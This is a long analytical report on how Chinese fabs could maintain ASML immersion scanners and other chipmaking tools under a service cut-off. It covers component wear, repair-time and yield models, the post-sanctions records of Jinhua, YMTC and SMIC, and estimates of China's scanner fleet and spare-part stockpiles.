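Here N is the number of pulses, I the energy per unit area in each pulse, and τ the length of the pulse. The exponent b depends on the glass, and was 0.62 and 0.86 in the team's two published examples. Because b is below 1, the damage accumulates more slowly as the lens ages. With b at 0.62, the total compaction of a lens that has run steadily for five years grows by only about 12% in the sixth.

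Algots and colleagues give no lifetime in years, and their tests predate almost all the immersion scanners now in China. Designers can choose glasses in which the two effects nearly cancel, and scanners can shift some lens elements to correct slow changes. Contamination could damage the lens faster, because its last element touches the water. If a lens failed, a fab would need help from ASML and its lens maker, Zeiss.

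### Water, wafer stage and sensors

A hood around the bottom of the lens holds water in the gap above the moving wafer and uses an inward flow of gas to stop leaks. Chemicals leach from the resist into the water and can reach the lens and wafer stage, as the book chapter *Resist Leaching and Water Uptake* explains. When the hood passes over the wafer's edge, the moving water can damage the films there and carry particles to the stage or the printed area, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Influence of immersion lithography on wafer edge defectivity* (2008). *Immersion defectivity study with volume production immersion lithography tool* (2007) recommends cleaning with a liquid after accidental contamination. Fab staff can do much of this cleaning themselves, but defects could rise within days if they neglected it.

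According to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*, the stage that carries the wafer accelerates at up to 7 g, and sensors measure its position 20,000 times a second to within 60 picometres, less than the width of an atom. At the quoted maximum of 275 wafers an hour, with almost 100 exposures on each, the machine makes more than 600,000 exposures a day. The stage floats on magnets, which eliminates most friction, but its cables and hoses flex with every movement.

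The wafer rests on a table covered in tiny pillars that wear down. *Lithography supports with defined burltop topography* says the pillars usually cover about 1% of the table and that the shape of their tops affects overlay and the table's lifetime. *Lithographic Apparatus, Substrate Table, And Method*, an ASML patent application by Lipson, Achanta and colleagues (2022), proposes adding finer bumps, 10 to 50 nm high, on top of the pillars. A few tens of nanometres of wear could remove these bumps. Albert and Compen (2013), in *Substrate Table, Lithographic Apparatus and Device Manufacturing Method*, note that in extreme-ultraviolet scanners an uneven table bends the wafer, which can cause overlay and focus errors.

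Experiments at the Advanced Research Center for Nanolithography, a Dutch institute with ASML as its industrial partner, suggest that laboratory tests can underestimate this wear. *Friction and nanoscale wear* (Van Rensselar, 2026) reports that a sapphire ball sliding over a fresh patch of silicon each time caused seven times as much wear as one going back and forth over the same patch, where debris built up into a protective layer. A wafer table also meets a fresh surface with every new wafer. In another test, a diamond coating lost between 0.05 and 0.1 nm with each 20-micrometre stroke. These results can't be used to calculate a wafer table's service life, because the pressures and movements inside a scanner are different.

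Sensors in the table measure focus, position and the projected image. They have a water-repellent coating because they also pass under the water. According to the patent *Object in a lithographic apparatus* (2023), ultraviolet light breaks down this coating until droplets stay on the sensor, where they disturb the focus readings and cool the sensor as they dry. The coating can also shrink and tear, exposing a layer that oxidises and makes the readings drift. Thin adhesive seals bridge the gaps around the sensors, and strain in a seal can move a sensor and cause overlay errors, according to ASML's patent application *Surface member* (2026). A faulty sensor can be hard to notice because the scanner uses its readings to correct itself, so it may print in the wrong place without raising an alarm.

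### Control software

The machines' software depends on calibration data that go out of date as the machines change. *Model Augmentation for thermo-mechanical hysteretic dynamics* (2026) shows how hard some corrections are to calculate. In extreme-ultraviolet scanners, heat from the exposure can deform the wafer enough to cause overlay errors of up to 4 nm. Friction with the pillars that support the wafer makes the deformation depend on what happened to the wafer earlier, so the researchers added a neural network to a conventional physical model to predict it. Immersion scanners have different heat loads but also need corrections for heating. As the wafer table wears and its friction changes, old corrections may become less accurate.

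After a cut-off, a fab could keep using the software it already had, but it might struggle to calibrate a replacement stage or sensor. It is unclear from the outside how much of the service software would work without ASML's authorisation.

| Scanner part | Signs of trouble | Life given in these documents | Who can replace or restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser chamber and optics | Rising voltage, erratic pulses, wider band of wavelengths | About 7 to 29 months, depending on part and model | Trained engineers, with modules from Cymer or Gigaphoton |
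| Projection lens | Growing distortion of the image | No figure in years | ASML and Zeiss |
| Water-handling unit | More particles and water marks | None | Fab staff can clean it; ASML supplies the hood |
| Wafer stage and table | Local focus errors, uneven overlay | None | Fab staff may fit a spare table; a stage normally needs ASML |
| Sensors | Readings that disagree with separate measurements | None | ASML |
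| Control software | Failed calibrations, faults that staff can't diagnose | Does not wear | ASML |

### Etching, deposition and measurement machines

Etching machines consume parts fastest. The plasma that etches the wafer also erodes the ring around it, the plate that distributes the gas, and the chamber lining. Some of these parts last only weeks or months, depending on the recipe. Worn parts shed particles and change the etching rate, usually near the wafer's edge first. Vacuum pumps, power supplies and the chucks that grip the wafer last much longer but can fail suddenly.

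A deposition machine coats its own walls along with the wafer. If the film grows too thick it flakes off, so the machine regularly cleans itself with a reactive gas. The gas slowly corrodes the heater and other parts. Engineers look for particles and changes in film thickness. A fab has many etching and deposition chambers, so losing one usually matters less than losing a scanner.

Measurement machines wear less, but they need regular calibration against reference samples, and their lamps, lasers and electron sources need replacing. Without good measurements, a fab can't tell which of its other machines has drifted. If some measurement machines are out of service, the fab may have to measure fewer points. Overlay varies across a wafer, and measuring it at only a few points leaves considerable uncertainty about the rest, according to *Calibration-based overlay sensing with minimal-footprint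 targets* (2021).

Etching machines need the largest steady supply of parts, but many of those parts are simple shapes in silicon, quartz or ceramic that another company could make. Measurement machines probably depend more on their makers, because the optics, detectors and software are hard to copy. Scanners depend on vendor parts more than any other machine in the fab.

### Repair time and availability

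Engineers usually calculate availability from two averages. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long a machine runs before it breaks down, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then stays out of use, including any wait for parts or specialists:

availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

This version covers only breakdowns, and planned maintenance takes more hours on top of that. The figures below are illustrative because ASML and its Chinese customers don't appear to publish their own.

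| Mean time between failures | Mean time to repair | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 15 hours | 97% |
| 250 hours | 15 hours | 94% |
| 500 hours | 150 hours | 77% |
| 250 hours | 150 hours | 63% |

Doubling the number of breakdowns lowers a machine's availability by only 3 percentage points if repairs stay quick. A tenfold rise in repair time lowers it by 20 points, even if the machine breaks down no more often. A service cut-off could therefore greatly reduce availability before any extra wear set in, because each repair would take longer.

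A few very long repairs could raise the average to 150 hours. That would happen if 19 repairs in 20 still took 15 hours and the twentieth took about 2,700 hours, or nearly four months. A single wait for a critical module could last that long. In this example, each scanner would have such a wait about once every year and a half. A fab could lose a fifth of its scanner time this way even if its technicians fixed nearly every fault as fast as ASML did.

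A scanner also has many parts whose failure can stop it. If failures are random and independent, their rates add, so a machine with ten modules that each fail on average every 5,000 hours (about seven months) will fail on average every 500 hours. If the factory had spares for only nine of the modules, the machine would still stop when the tenth failed.

### Overlay drift in multipatterned layers

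Drift does the most harm where a fab prints one layer in several exposures. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* gives an overlay of 1.5 nm for ASML's NXT:2100i, an immersion scanner from 2022. It gives a metal pitch of about 64 nm for 14 nm-class chips and 40 nm for 7 nm-class chips. The wider pitch of 14 nm-class chips leaves more room for error and needs fewer exposures.

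Misalignment directly changes the gaps between lines only in kinds of multipatterning that print neighbouring lines in separate exposures. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, which turns each printed line into four, films on the sides of the lines set their spacing, so alignment matters mainly for the exposures that cut the lines and connect them to other layers. SemiAnalysis is wrong to say that this technique requires aligning four layers of lithography.

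A simplified example shows how suddenly losses can grow. Suppose a chip needs 30 critical exposures and fails if any one is misaligned by more than 4 nm. An older chip also needs 30, but tolerates 8 nm. Assume the alignment errors are independent and normally distributed around zero.

| Standard deviation of misalignment | Chips surviving, 4 nm tolerance | Chips surviving, 8 nm tolerance |
|---|---|---|
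| 1.0 nm | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1.5 nm | 79% | Almost 100% |
| 2.0 nm | 25% | 99.8% |

An extra half-nanometre of error ruins a fifth of the finer chips and almost none of the coarser ones. A full extra nanometre ruins most of the finer chips. A real fab would lose fewer chips, because it corrects the scanner and reprints bad exposures. A steady shift of the whole pattern is fairly easy to correct, but errors from a worn table or an unreliable sensor are harder because they can vary across the wafer and from one wafer to the next.

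A scanner too inaccurate for 7 nm-class production but still good enough for 28 nm chips would count as available, even though the fab had lost some of its capacity to make AI chips.

### Why large AI dies lose most

For random defects, the simple yield model given earlier is Y = exp(−AD), with A the area of the die and D the density of fatal defects. If D rises from 0.15 to 0.20 per square centimetre in an illustrative fab, the yield of a 6 cm² AI die falls from 41% to 30%, while that of a 1 cm² die falls only from 86% to 82%. The fab loses 26% of its working AI dies but 5% of the small ones. Those proportions depend only on the size of the rise:

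share of working dies lost = 1 − exp(−A × rise in D)

A cleaner or dirtier fab would also lose 26% of its AI dies from the same rise of 0.05. That rise adds only about 35 fatal defects to a 300 mm wafer. A flaking deposition chamber, worn etching parts or dirty immersion water could cause them.

Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the formula predicts. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so outsiders can't calculate its true losses. None of these documents shows how much defect density would rise after a year without vendor servicing.

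### Losses in weeks, months and years

In the first weeks, most losses would come from slower repairs and calibration. A fault that ASML's specialists could diagnose in a day might take local engineers a week, and a broken part with no spare would stop a scanner at once. Etching and deposition machines could also run short of consumables, but only if the fab had little in stock. Yields on multipatterned layers could slip early, although the loss might not show up in finished chips for up to three months.

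Over the following months, the lasers would probably determine how fast the fleet declined. If they needed service every 12 months and fabs had no spare modules, every laser would pass its service date within a year. By then some would have stopped, and others would still be firing with a poorer beam. That is close to the one-year forecasts. If fabs instead held enough modules for one full round of services, most of this loss would come a year later. Worn tables and failing sensors would add to the decline, at a rate that nobody outside ASML and the fabs can estimate well.

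Damage to lens glass and most wear in the magnetic stages should take years to develop, but a collision or an electronic fault could disable a stage at any time.

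## Chinese fabs that have already lost American service

Some Chinese chipmakers have already spent years without support from the American companies that built many of their machines. Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker, lost its American suppliers in 2018, and YMTC and SMIC's advanced fabs lost American servicing in October 2022. These cases are imperfect natural experiments because YMTC and SMIC also lost access to new American machines, kept their Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and went through a slump and then a boom in the chip market.

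### Fujian Jinhua, cut off while starting up

Jinhua was building a fab in south-eastern China for DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers. Its Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), was developing the manufacturing process. According to Wikipedia's *Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit*, the first phase was due to be completed in September 2018 and the planned output was $6 billion a year, though an editor's note there asks for a better source.

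The American memory maker Micron sued both companies in December 2017 over stolen DRAM technology, according to Yicai Global. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, which bars anyone from sending it American goods, software or technology without a licence. Jinhua was the first Chinese chipmaker that Washington stopped from buying American chipmaking machines, and McGuire says it "nearly went out of business". UMC suspended its part of the project soon after the listing.

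A fab depends on its suppliers most while it is being set up, when their engineers assemble each machine on site, test it and tune it until it can run the customer's process. Jinhua lost that help at nearly the same time as it lost further deliveries and the company developing its process, before it had a production line earning money. Its near-collapse is therefore much better evidence about starting a fab without suppliers than about keeping one running.

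CXMT, another state-backed DRAM start-up of the same period, offers a rough comparison. Washington didn't put it on the Entity List, and it came under the October 2022 restrictions on American support only after it had working production lines. In July 2026 CXMT, by then China's leading DRAM maker, raised 66.6 billion yuan in the largest share offering ever on Shanghai's STAR Market (Caixin Global, 2026). Export controls don't explain the whole difference between the two companies, since CXMT used different technology and wasn't defending itself in an American criminal court.

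A judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua in February 2024, more than five years after the listing, according to The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024). Little reliable news of the fab has appeared since then. An anonymous forum user, sunnymaxi, wrote in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* that the fab had begun mass production of 19 nm DRAM with typical industry yields and planned to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If that is true, Jinhua recovered, but many years behind schedule.

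### YMTC, four years on

YMTC, in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. When the October 2022 rule took effect, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research stopped supplying it with machines for chips of 128 or more layers and stopped supporting the ones it had. ASML told its American employees to stop serving any customer in China while it studied the rule. In *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*, Tom's Hardware predicted that YMTC would "sooner or later" have to scale down or even stop production if its own staff couldn't install and repair the machines, though it considered a complete stop unlikely. YMTC had spent the preceding weeks buying all the machines and spare parts it could. In December 2022 it joined Jinhua on the Entity List.

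YMTC kept producing chips after it lost American service. By August 2026 its first two production phases were running at their full capacity of about 160,000 wafers a month, according to Caixin Global. Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs*, citing Reuters, gives a figure of 200,000 for the same two fabs. *YMTC Aims to Become the World's Largest NAND Manufacturer* reports that the company used 98.02% of its capacity in the first quarter of 2026.

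YMTC's share of the world market also grew. UBS estimated it at 11.8% for 2025 (Evertiq, 2026), and Counterpoint Research estimated it at 14% of shipments in the second quarter of 2026 (Caixin Global). Because the estimates come from different firms, the real rise may be smaller or larger than the gap between them. YMTC can also gain share without making more wafers, because it keeps adding layers to its chips. It began mass-producing 232-layer chips in 2022 and now makes 294-layer ones, which store about 27% more data per wafer, other things being equal.

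The controls did disrupt YMTC's expansion, according to Caixin Global, and a third production phase will start only around the end of 2026. Caixin Global says the phase has a planned capacity of 100,000 wafers a month, and DigiTimes expects it to reach 50,000 in 2027. More than half of the machines in the new fab come from Chinese suppliers, including some that stack the layers of the chip. Since the US added YMTC to the Entity List, the company has worked more closely with one of these suppliers, AMEC.

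Few people in the industry expected this in 2023. DIIS cited a UBS survey in which 70% of respondents rated Chinese machines worse than foreign ones for stability, precision and reliability. Only 3% expected Chinese companies to enter the market for the most critical machines within three years. The respondents may still prove right about those machines, because a fab can buy more than half of its equipment in China and still import the most critical ones.

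YMTC doesn't publish its yields, and its profits are a poor substitute. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, jumped from 35.30% in 2025 to 76.77% in the first quarter of 2026. But TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026) reports that its average NAND price rose by 172.72% over the same period. That alone accounts for nearly all of the change:

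new margin = 1 − (1 − 0.353) ÷ 2.727 ≈ 76%

So the cost of making each chip probably changed little. A collapse in yield in early 2026 would have raised that cost, and a big improvement would have lowered it. The calculation is approximate because the price is for NAND only, while the margin is for the whole company.

The year after the withdrawal is harder to judge. YMTC's gross margin was only 5.45% in 2023, and its parent company's revenue more than doubled in 2024. Poor maintenance in 2023 followed by recovery would produce that pattern, but so would the slump in memory prices, which pushed the NAND businesses of much larger rivals into losses that year. Without wafer or yield figures for 2023, there is no good way to separate the two explanations.

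YMTC's experience is still the best evidence of how losing American service affects etching and deposition machines. YMTC makes its chips by depositing a tall stack of films and etching narrow holes through all of them, and Lam and Applied Materials are leading makers of the machines for this work. The evidence is weaker for scanners because YMTC's chips don't need the finest lithography. Memory chips also contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones, so they tolerate some defects that would ruin a processor.

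### SMIC's advanced fabs

SMIC went onto the Entity List in 2020, and the October 2022 rule ended all American maintenance at its advanced fabs, including help over the internet. In 2023 DIIS wrote that SMIC could no longer get machines serviced for 14 nm-class and finer processes, and it considered the company's 7 nm-class process very inefficient. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC. McGuire testified that the SMIC South fab also kept growing. ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing SMIC's machines, so DIIS was wrong that SMIC could no longer get service.

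SMIC has found it harder to move to finer processes. McGuire testified that China still couldn't mass-produce chips more advanced than 7 nm-class, and that its best fabs had gone from two generations behind the leaders in 2019 to three generations behind. The lack of extreme-ultraviolet scanners probably explains much of this, so the loss of American service engineers may have played only a small part.

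SMIC doesn't report the output of its advanced fabs separately, and the figures for the whole company are easy to misread.

| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2022 | $1,842 million | 40.7% |
| October–December 2022 | $1,621 million | 32.0% |
| January–March 2023 | $1,462 million | 20.8% |
| January–March 2024 | $1,750 million | 13.7% |
| January–March 2025 | $2,247 million | 22.5% |
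| January–March 2026 | $2,505 million | 20.1% |
| April–June 2026 | $3,006 million | 25.3% |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from SMIC's *中芯國際截至 2023年 3月 31日止三個月未經審核業績公佈* (2023), a results announcement. Revenue fell by a fifth in the year that included the American withdrawal. The fall is poor evidence of damage from lost service, because demand for phones and computers was weak around the world at the time, and idle capacity lowers a chipmaker's margin. The growth since then is also poor evidence that the advanced fabs are healthy. Higher prices contributed to the jump in the second quarter of 2026, according to Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Trans)* (2026), a record of that quarter's earnings call. SMIC (2026) expected revenue to rise by another 2 to 4% in the third quarter.

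Most of SMIC's wafers carry older kinds of chips. If its advanced fabs made, say, 5% of its wafers and lost a third of their output, the company's total output would fall by less than 2%. Its shipments can change by far more than that in an ordinary quarter.

### The yield loss of early 2025

SMIC reported one serious yield problem after the Americans left. In February 2025 it forecast that revenue would grow by 6 to 8% in the first quarter, but revenue grew by 1.8%, roughly $90 million to $140 million short of the forecast. It then forecast a drop of 4 to 6% for the second quarter, compared with a projected rise of about 8%, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by Nenni (2025) in *Chipmaker SMIC reports 161% surge in first quarter profit*.

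Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, explained the shortfall on an earnings call on 9 May. According to SMM's *Direct Coverage of SMIC's Earnings Call* (2025), he said that something unexpected had gone wrong during annual maintenance after the February forecast, reducing process precision and yield. He said some new equipment had also performed inadequately during validation. GMT8 Press' *SMIC International* (2025) adds that SMIC had brought in a lot of new equipment that quarter. Zhao called the trouble an isolated event and expected its effects to last four to five months.

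Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* blamed the yield problems on American sanctions. It pointed out that American toolmakers are not allowed to service their advanced machines in China, and that SMIC's own engineers are not formally qualified to do the work, so accidents may happen. The link to sanctions was the outlet's own inference. Zhao does not mention American service in SMM's account of the call or in the minutes in Dolphin Research's *SMIC (Minutes)* (2025).

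SMIC's figures also conflict with the Tom's Hardware article's claims that average prices held steady and that SMIC lost revenue because it had fewer good wafers to sell. SMIC shipped 15.1% more wafers than in the previous quarter (SMIC, 2025), but its revenue per wafer fell by about 11.5%. SMIC is a contract chipmaker whose customers pay by the wafer, so when some of the chips on a wafer didn't work, it delivered the wafer anyway and lowered the price.

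Faulty wafers only partly explain the lower average price. Finet, a Hong Kong financial site, attributes the fall partly to customers stocking up on chips made on 8-inch wafers, which are smaller and sell for less. SMIC's non-wafer income also fell by about $58 million, so the maintenance accident and new machines may not explain the whole shortfall against the forecast.

Tom's Hardware also inferred that SMIC had diverted between $30 million and $75 million of research money to fixing its new machines, because research spending had dropped to about $150 million. Zhao said the spending dropped because customers had placed many urgent orders, and SMIC had filled them with capacity it would normally have used for research.

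The trouble may not have happened in a fab that had lost American service. SMIC's discounts applied at least partly to 12-inch wafers, which it uses for a wide range of chips, from display drivers to the 7 nm-class processors it makes for Huawei. The ban on American servicing covers only its advanced fabs. If the accident happened on a line for 28 nm or 40 nm chips, American engineers could have been allowed to work there.

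The company's silence proves little, though, because SMIC has good reasons not to tell customers and investors that it can't maintain its machines, and not to tell Washington that US controls are working. Its results do mention shortages of parts, software and "service supports", but only in a long list of standard risks, which SMIC's *2025 Annual Report* repeats.

Sanctions could also have contributed indirectly. SMIC's advanced fabs can't legally receive new American machines, so SMIC may have been trying out Chinese ones that needed more adjustment. Tom's Hardware suggests instead that toolmakers had shipped machines in a hurry without assembling and testing them first. Zhao didn't say who made the machines.

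New equipment causes trouble in any fab, and SMIC was adding a lot of it, which seems a likelier explanation for Zhao's second problem than the absence of American engineers. The maintenance accident fits the sanctions explanation better, but SMIC's staff had already maintained the advanced fabs for two years without American help. If Zhao was right that the accident was isolated, that work had gone reasonably well. Worn machines could still make accidents more likely each year, so a second accident of this kind would be much stronger evidence for the sanctions explanation.

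SMIC recovered about as quickly as Zhao had predicted. Second-quarter revenue fell by only 1.7%. Average prices dropped by a further 6.4%, which Zhao attributed to the "production fluctuations" and a changed mix of products, according to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Q2-2025 Earnings Call*. A second set of minutes from Dolphin Research, also titled *SMIC (Minutes)* (2025), records that discounted 12-inch orders were returning to normal prices by the August call. The repair therefore took a few months even though ASML and Tokyo Electron were still serving the company.

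SMIC's utilisation rate rose from 85.5% to 89.6% in the quarter when its yield fell. The company calculates this rate by dividing the wafers it finishes by the wafers it could have made, so a wafer with many dead chips counts as much as a good one. The rate of around 95% that SMIC reported for mid-2026 therefore doesn't rule out poor yields, and neither does YMTC's 98% if it uses a similar formula.

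### How much service and equipment the fabs kept

YMTC and SMIC lost only part of their foreign support when American firms withdrew, because ASML and Tokyo Electron kept servicing their own machines and sold more of them. McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that the two companies' revenue from Chinese buyers off limits to American firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only half. A fab that couldn't get an American etching machine repaired could often buy a Japanese replacement.

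American equipment had other routes into China. DIIS heard from people in the industry that SMIC had used American machines supplied from South-East Asia before October 2022, and it thought the new rule had closed that route. McGuire testified that until December 2024, foreign subsidiaries of American toolmakers could still sell certain machines to certain fabs on the Entity List without a licence. Both accounts may be right, because the October 2022 rule was strictest for advanced fabs and for work by Americans.

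Some of SMIC's subsidiaries, and YMTC's affiliate XMC, also have looser licensing terms than their parent companies. McGuire warns that they could pass equipment to the restricted fabs. The congressional investigation found that YMTC and SMIC Beijing were among the thirty largest customers of every major American toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. Part of that spending came before the October 2022 rule, and some may have gone to SMIC's older Beijing fabs rather than its advanced ones. But American companies sold more than $20 billion of chipmaking machines to China in 2024 alone, and some spare parts probably reached the restricted fabs.

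New machines can hide the decline of old ones. Suppose a fab has 100 machines that are fit to run 90% of the time, which gives it the equivalent of 90 machines running constantly. Over two years without service, their availability falls to 75%, but the fab buys 30 new machines that are fit to run 90% of the time. It now has the equivalent of 102 machines running constantly, so its output can rise by 13% even though the original machines produce a sixth less.

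According to McGuire, China took 90 of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Those 90 equal about a quarter of China's whole fleet, as estimated by @lithos_graphein. A service cut-off under the MATCH Act would come with limits on new machines, so the fabs could not rely on new purchases to offset the loss of service.

Little is public about who took over the Americans' work. In October 2022 Tom's Hardware wrote that nobody outside YMTC knew whether its engineers could maintain foreign machines. SMIC told investors in May 2025 that its 8-inch output had risen 18% without extra staff, but the ban never applied to those older lines. SMIC has become more guarded about advanced production. By the time DIIS wrote its brief, the company had removed its 14 nm process from the list on its website.

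### Did the fabs survive because the withdrawal was partial?

Supporters and opponents of a wider cut-off can both cite this history. 王 reported that Fouquet points to the fabs that kept running. McGuire points to the allied companies that stayed.

Tom's Hardware's *Intel, Samsung, and SK hynix hit by another abrupt US policy change* covers Washington's decision to end waivers that had let these companies send American equipment freely to their fabs in China. It warns that the fabs would be hard to maintain in the long run without American spare parts, but it also says that SMIC, YMTC and CXMT were still operating despite never having obtained American licences for chipmaking equipment. The claim about licences overstates how completely the three were cut off, given the looser terms for some of SMIC's subsidiaries.

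Fouquet's position is strongest for etching and deposition machines. The experts ChinaTalk cited expected Tokyo Electron's machines of these kinds to last a year at most. Yet two YMTC fabs that relied heavily on comparable American machines are running at full capacity four years after losing American service. If the experts' forecast also held for the American machines, YMTC would have had to replace most of them by late 2023, during a slump in which it was barely covering its manufacturing costs. It seems more likely that many of them kept working, with help from the parts YMTC had bought in advance and whatever reached it later.

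Measurement machines provide similar but weaker evidence. McGuire says that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies, led by KLA, hold the whole market for advanced ones. SMIC therefore had few places to buy substitutes when KLA's engineers left, but it later improved its 7 nm-class yields, which requires good measurements. However, it could have obtained newer KLA machines through one of the gaps in the rules.

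McGuire's argument is stronger for scanners, because ASML kept servicing them. If an American machine failed for good, a fab might buy a Japanese or Chinese one, but it would struggle to replace an immersion scanner. Losing every foreign supplier at once would also be harder on a fab than losing only the Americans, because it could no longer make up for one neglected machine by buying another.

Jinhua came closest to losing all support from equipment makers at once. It nearly failed, but it had no finished production line to maintain, whereas a mature fab would start with trained staff, a working process and a stock of spare parts. There is no public record of a mature fab running immersion scanners for a year without ASML's support.

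## Spare parts, cannibalised machines and local repair

If ASML withdrew, Chinese fabs would have to keep their immersion scanners running with what was already in the country, including parts taken from other scanners. How long they could do this depends on how many scanners China has, how alike they are, and whether anyone other than ASML can refit their critical modules.

### The immersion fleet

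The most widely reported estimate of the number of immersion scanners in China is 343. The Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants to stop all sales of these scanners to China and to restrict spare parts and servicing for its advanced fabs, added up the scanners that China had imported since 2012. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported the figure on 5 October, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gave more detail the next day. It is unclear how many of the scanners still work.

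WinFuture breaks down the newer machines by model. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, adds the number of older ones.

| Model | Imported by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| NXT:1970i and older | About 45 |
| NXT:1980i | About 270 |
| NXT:2050i | 22 |
| NXT:2000i according to WinFuture, NXT:2100i according to Huxiu | 6 |

WinFuture gives a total of 296 for the NXT:1980i and newer models, but its numbers add up to 298, and only 298 is consistent with a fleet of 343. It also describes the 343 machines both as owned by Chinese chipmakers and as delivered to China. The second description could include scanners at Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China.

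The estimate by @lithos_graphein of 350 scanners "in operation" appeared seven weeks after the CTS figure and may be that figure rounded up. If so, it includes every imported scanner, though some of the oldest have probably been retired and some of the newest may not have been installed yet.

Other counts cover different machines. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) includes measurement machines and older kinds of scanner. CTS leaves out Nikon. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a supply-chain executive says that most Chinese production lines use ASML or Nikon machines. ASML makes about 90% of the world's immersion scanners, so if China bought them in the usual proportion, it would also have nearly 40 from Nikon. @lithos_graphein says that Nikon's scanners are as good as ASML's but can't get into advanced fabs. Nikon's parts wouldn't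 fit ASML's machines.

The table shows that nearly four-fifths of the fleet is one model, the NXT:1980i. This helps a fab short of spares because a part from one NXT:1980i has a reasonable chance of fitting another, although ASML has sold several versions of it.

### Three years of heavy buying

Chinese chipmakers began buying far more scanners in 2023, before new Dutch licensing rules took effect. In the first seven months of that year, China imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines, already more than ASML had projected for its sales there (Shen, 2023). South China Morning Post's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November* reports that 16 more machines, worth $762.7 million, arrived that November. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, described the purchases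 as a buying spree before access was cut off.

China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). As the title suggests, part of the surge came from filling a backlog of earlier orders rather than from hoarding.

CTS estimates that Chinese companies then bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in total, or about €65 million each. ASML's published accounts are not detailed enough to check this. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) also gets about 90 for 2024, by multiplying the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped worldwide that year by Chinese buyers' 70% share of its immersion scanner sales. McGuire's figure of 90 may come from a similar calculation.

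The 2025 figure of 89 looks less certain. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners worldwide that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, so 89 would be 68% of them. Yet China's share of ASML's total machine sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Both figures could be right, because the total includes extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which China can't buy. But CTS may have assumed that China's share of immersion scanners stayed about the same.

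If CTS is right about both years, just over half the fleet was at most two years old at the start of 2026. That should help with lenses and stages, but not much with lasers, which need new modules about once a year.

The fleet has probably grown since. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce (2026), but Huxiu reports that it recovered to 23% in the third. Those third-quarter sales were worth about €1.9 billion, enough for about 30 immersion scanners if Chinese buyers bought nothing else. The MATCH Act gave them a reason to hurry, but shipments also vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

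Most of these scanners presumably went to new production lines, but some may be in storage. Gerke reported in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that the machines China had hoarded should be enough for several years of expansion. If so, some scanners would still be unused when a cut-off began, and a fab could install them or take them apart for new modules. Nobody has published a count of the unused scanners.

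*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) explains that it is hard to tell from sales records where a machine ends up, because a supplier can deliver it to a warehouse and the buyer can later move it into any fab, restricted or not. An overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's fabs, so an advanced line can use machines that officially belong to its neighbour. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024. Chinese companies spent $38 billion with the five leading foreign toolmakers that year, 66% more than in 2022, according to CNAS (2025).

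### Evidence of hoarded parts

Much less public evidence is available about spare parts than about machines. Customs statistics group parts for many kinds of chipmaking machine under one broad heading, so a rise in imports could mean more laser chambers or more simple rings for etching machines. Company accounts usually combine spares with other inventory, and they tend to list uninstalled machines as construction in progress, along with half-finished buildings.

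A fab may also own fewer critical modules than it appears to, because chipmakers often rely on expensive spares that the vendor owns and keeps in a nearby warehouse. The fab would lose access to these spares in a cut-off unless it bought them first.

The clearest case of hoarding is still YMTC, which bought every machine and spare part it could in the weeks before it lost American service in 2022. Huxiu says that parts in stock would help Chinese fabs keep some scanners running after a cut-off, but gives no quantities. It also reports that ASML's worldwide revenue from servicing, parts and upgrades reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 67.6% more than a year earlier. Stockpiling by Chinese fabs may explain part of the increase, but chipmakers elsewhere were also paying for upgrades to meet demand for AI chips.

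A large stock of laser modules would take time to build. If 343 scanners each need one set a year, they would use about 225 sets in the 240 days that the House committee's version of the MATCH Act allows for negotiation. To end that period with another year's supply in stock, Chinese fabs would have to buy 568 sets, two and a half times the normal rate. Cymer and Gigaphoton would need to make the extra sets or divert them from customers in Taiwan and South Korea. Fabs that began buying when the bill appeared in April 2026 would have had longer to build their stock.

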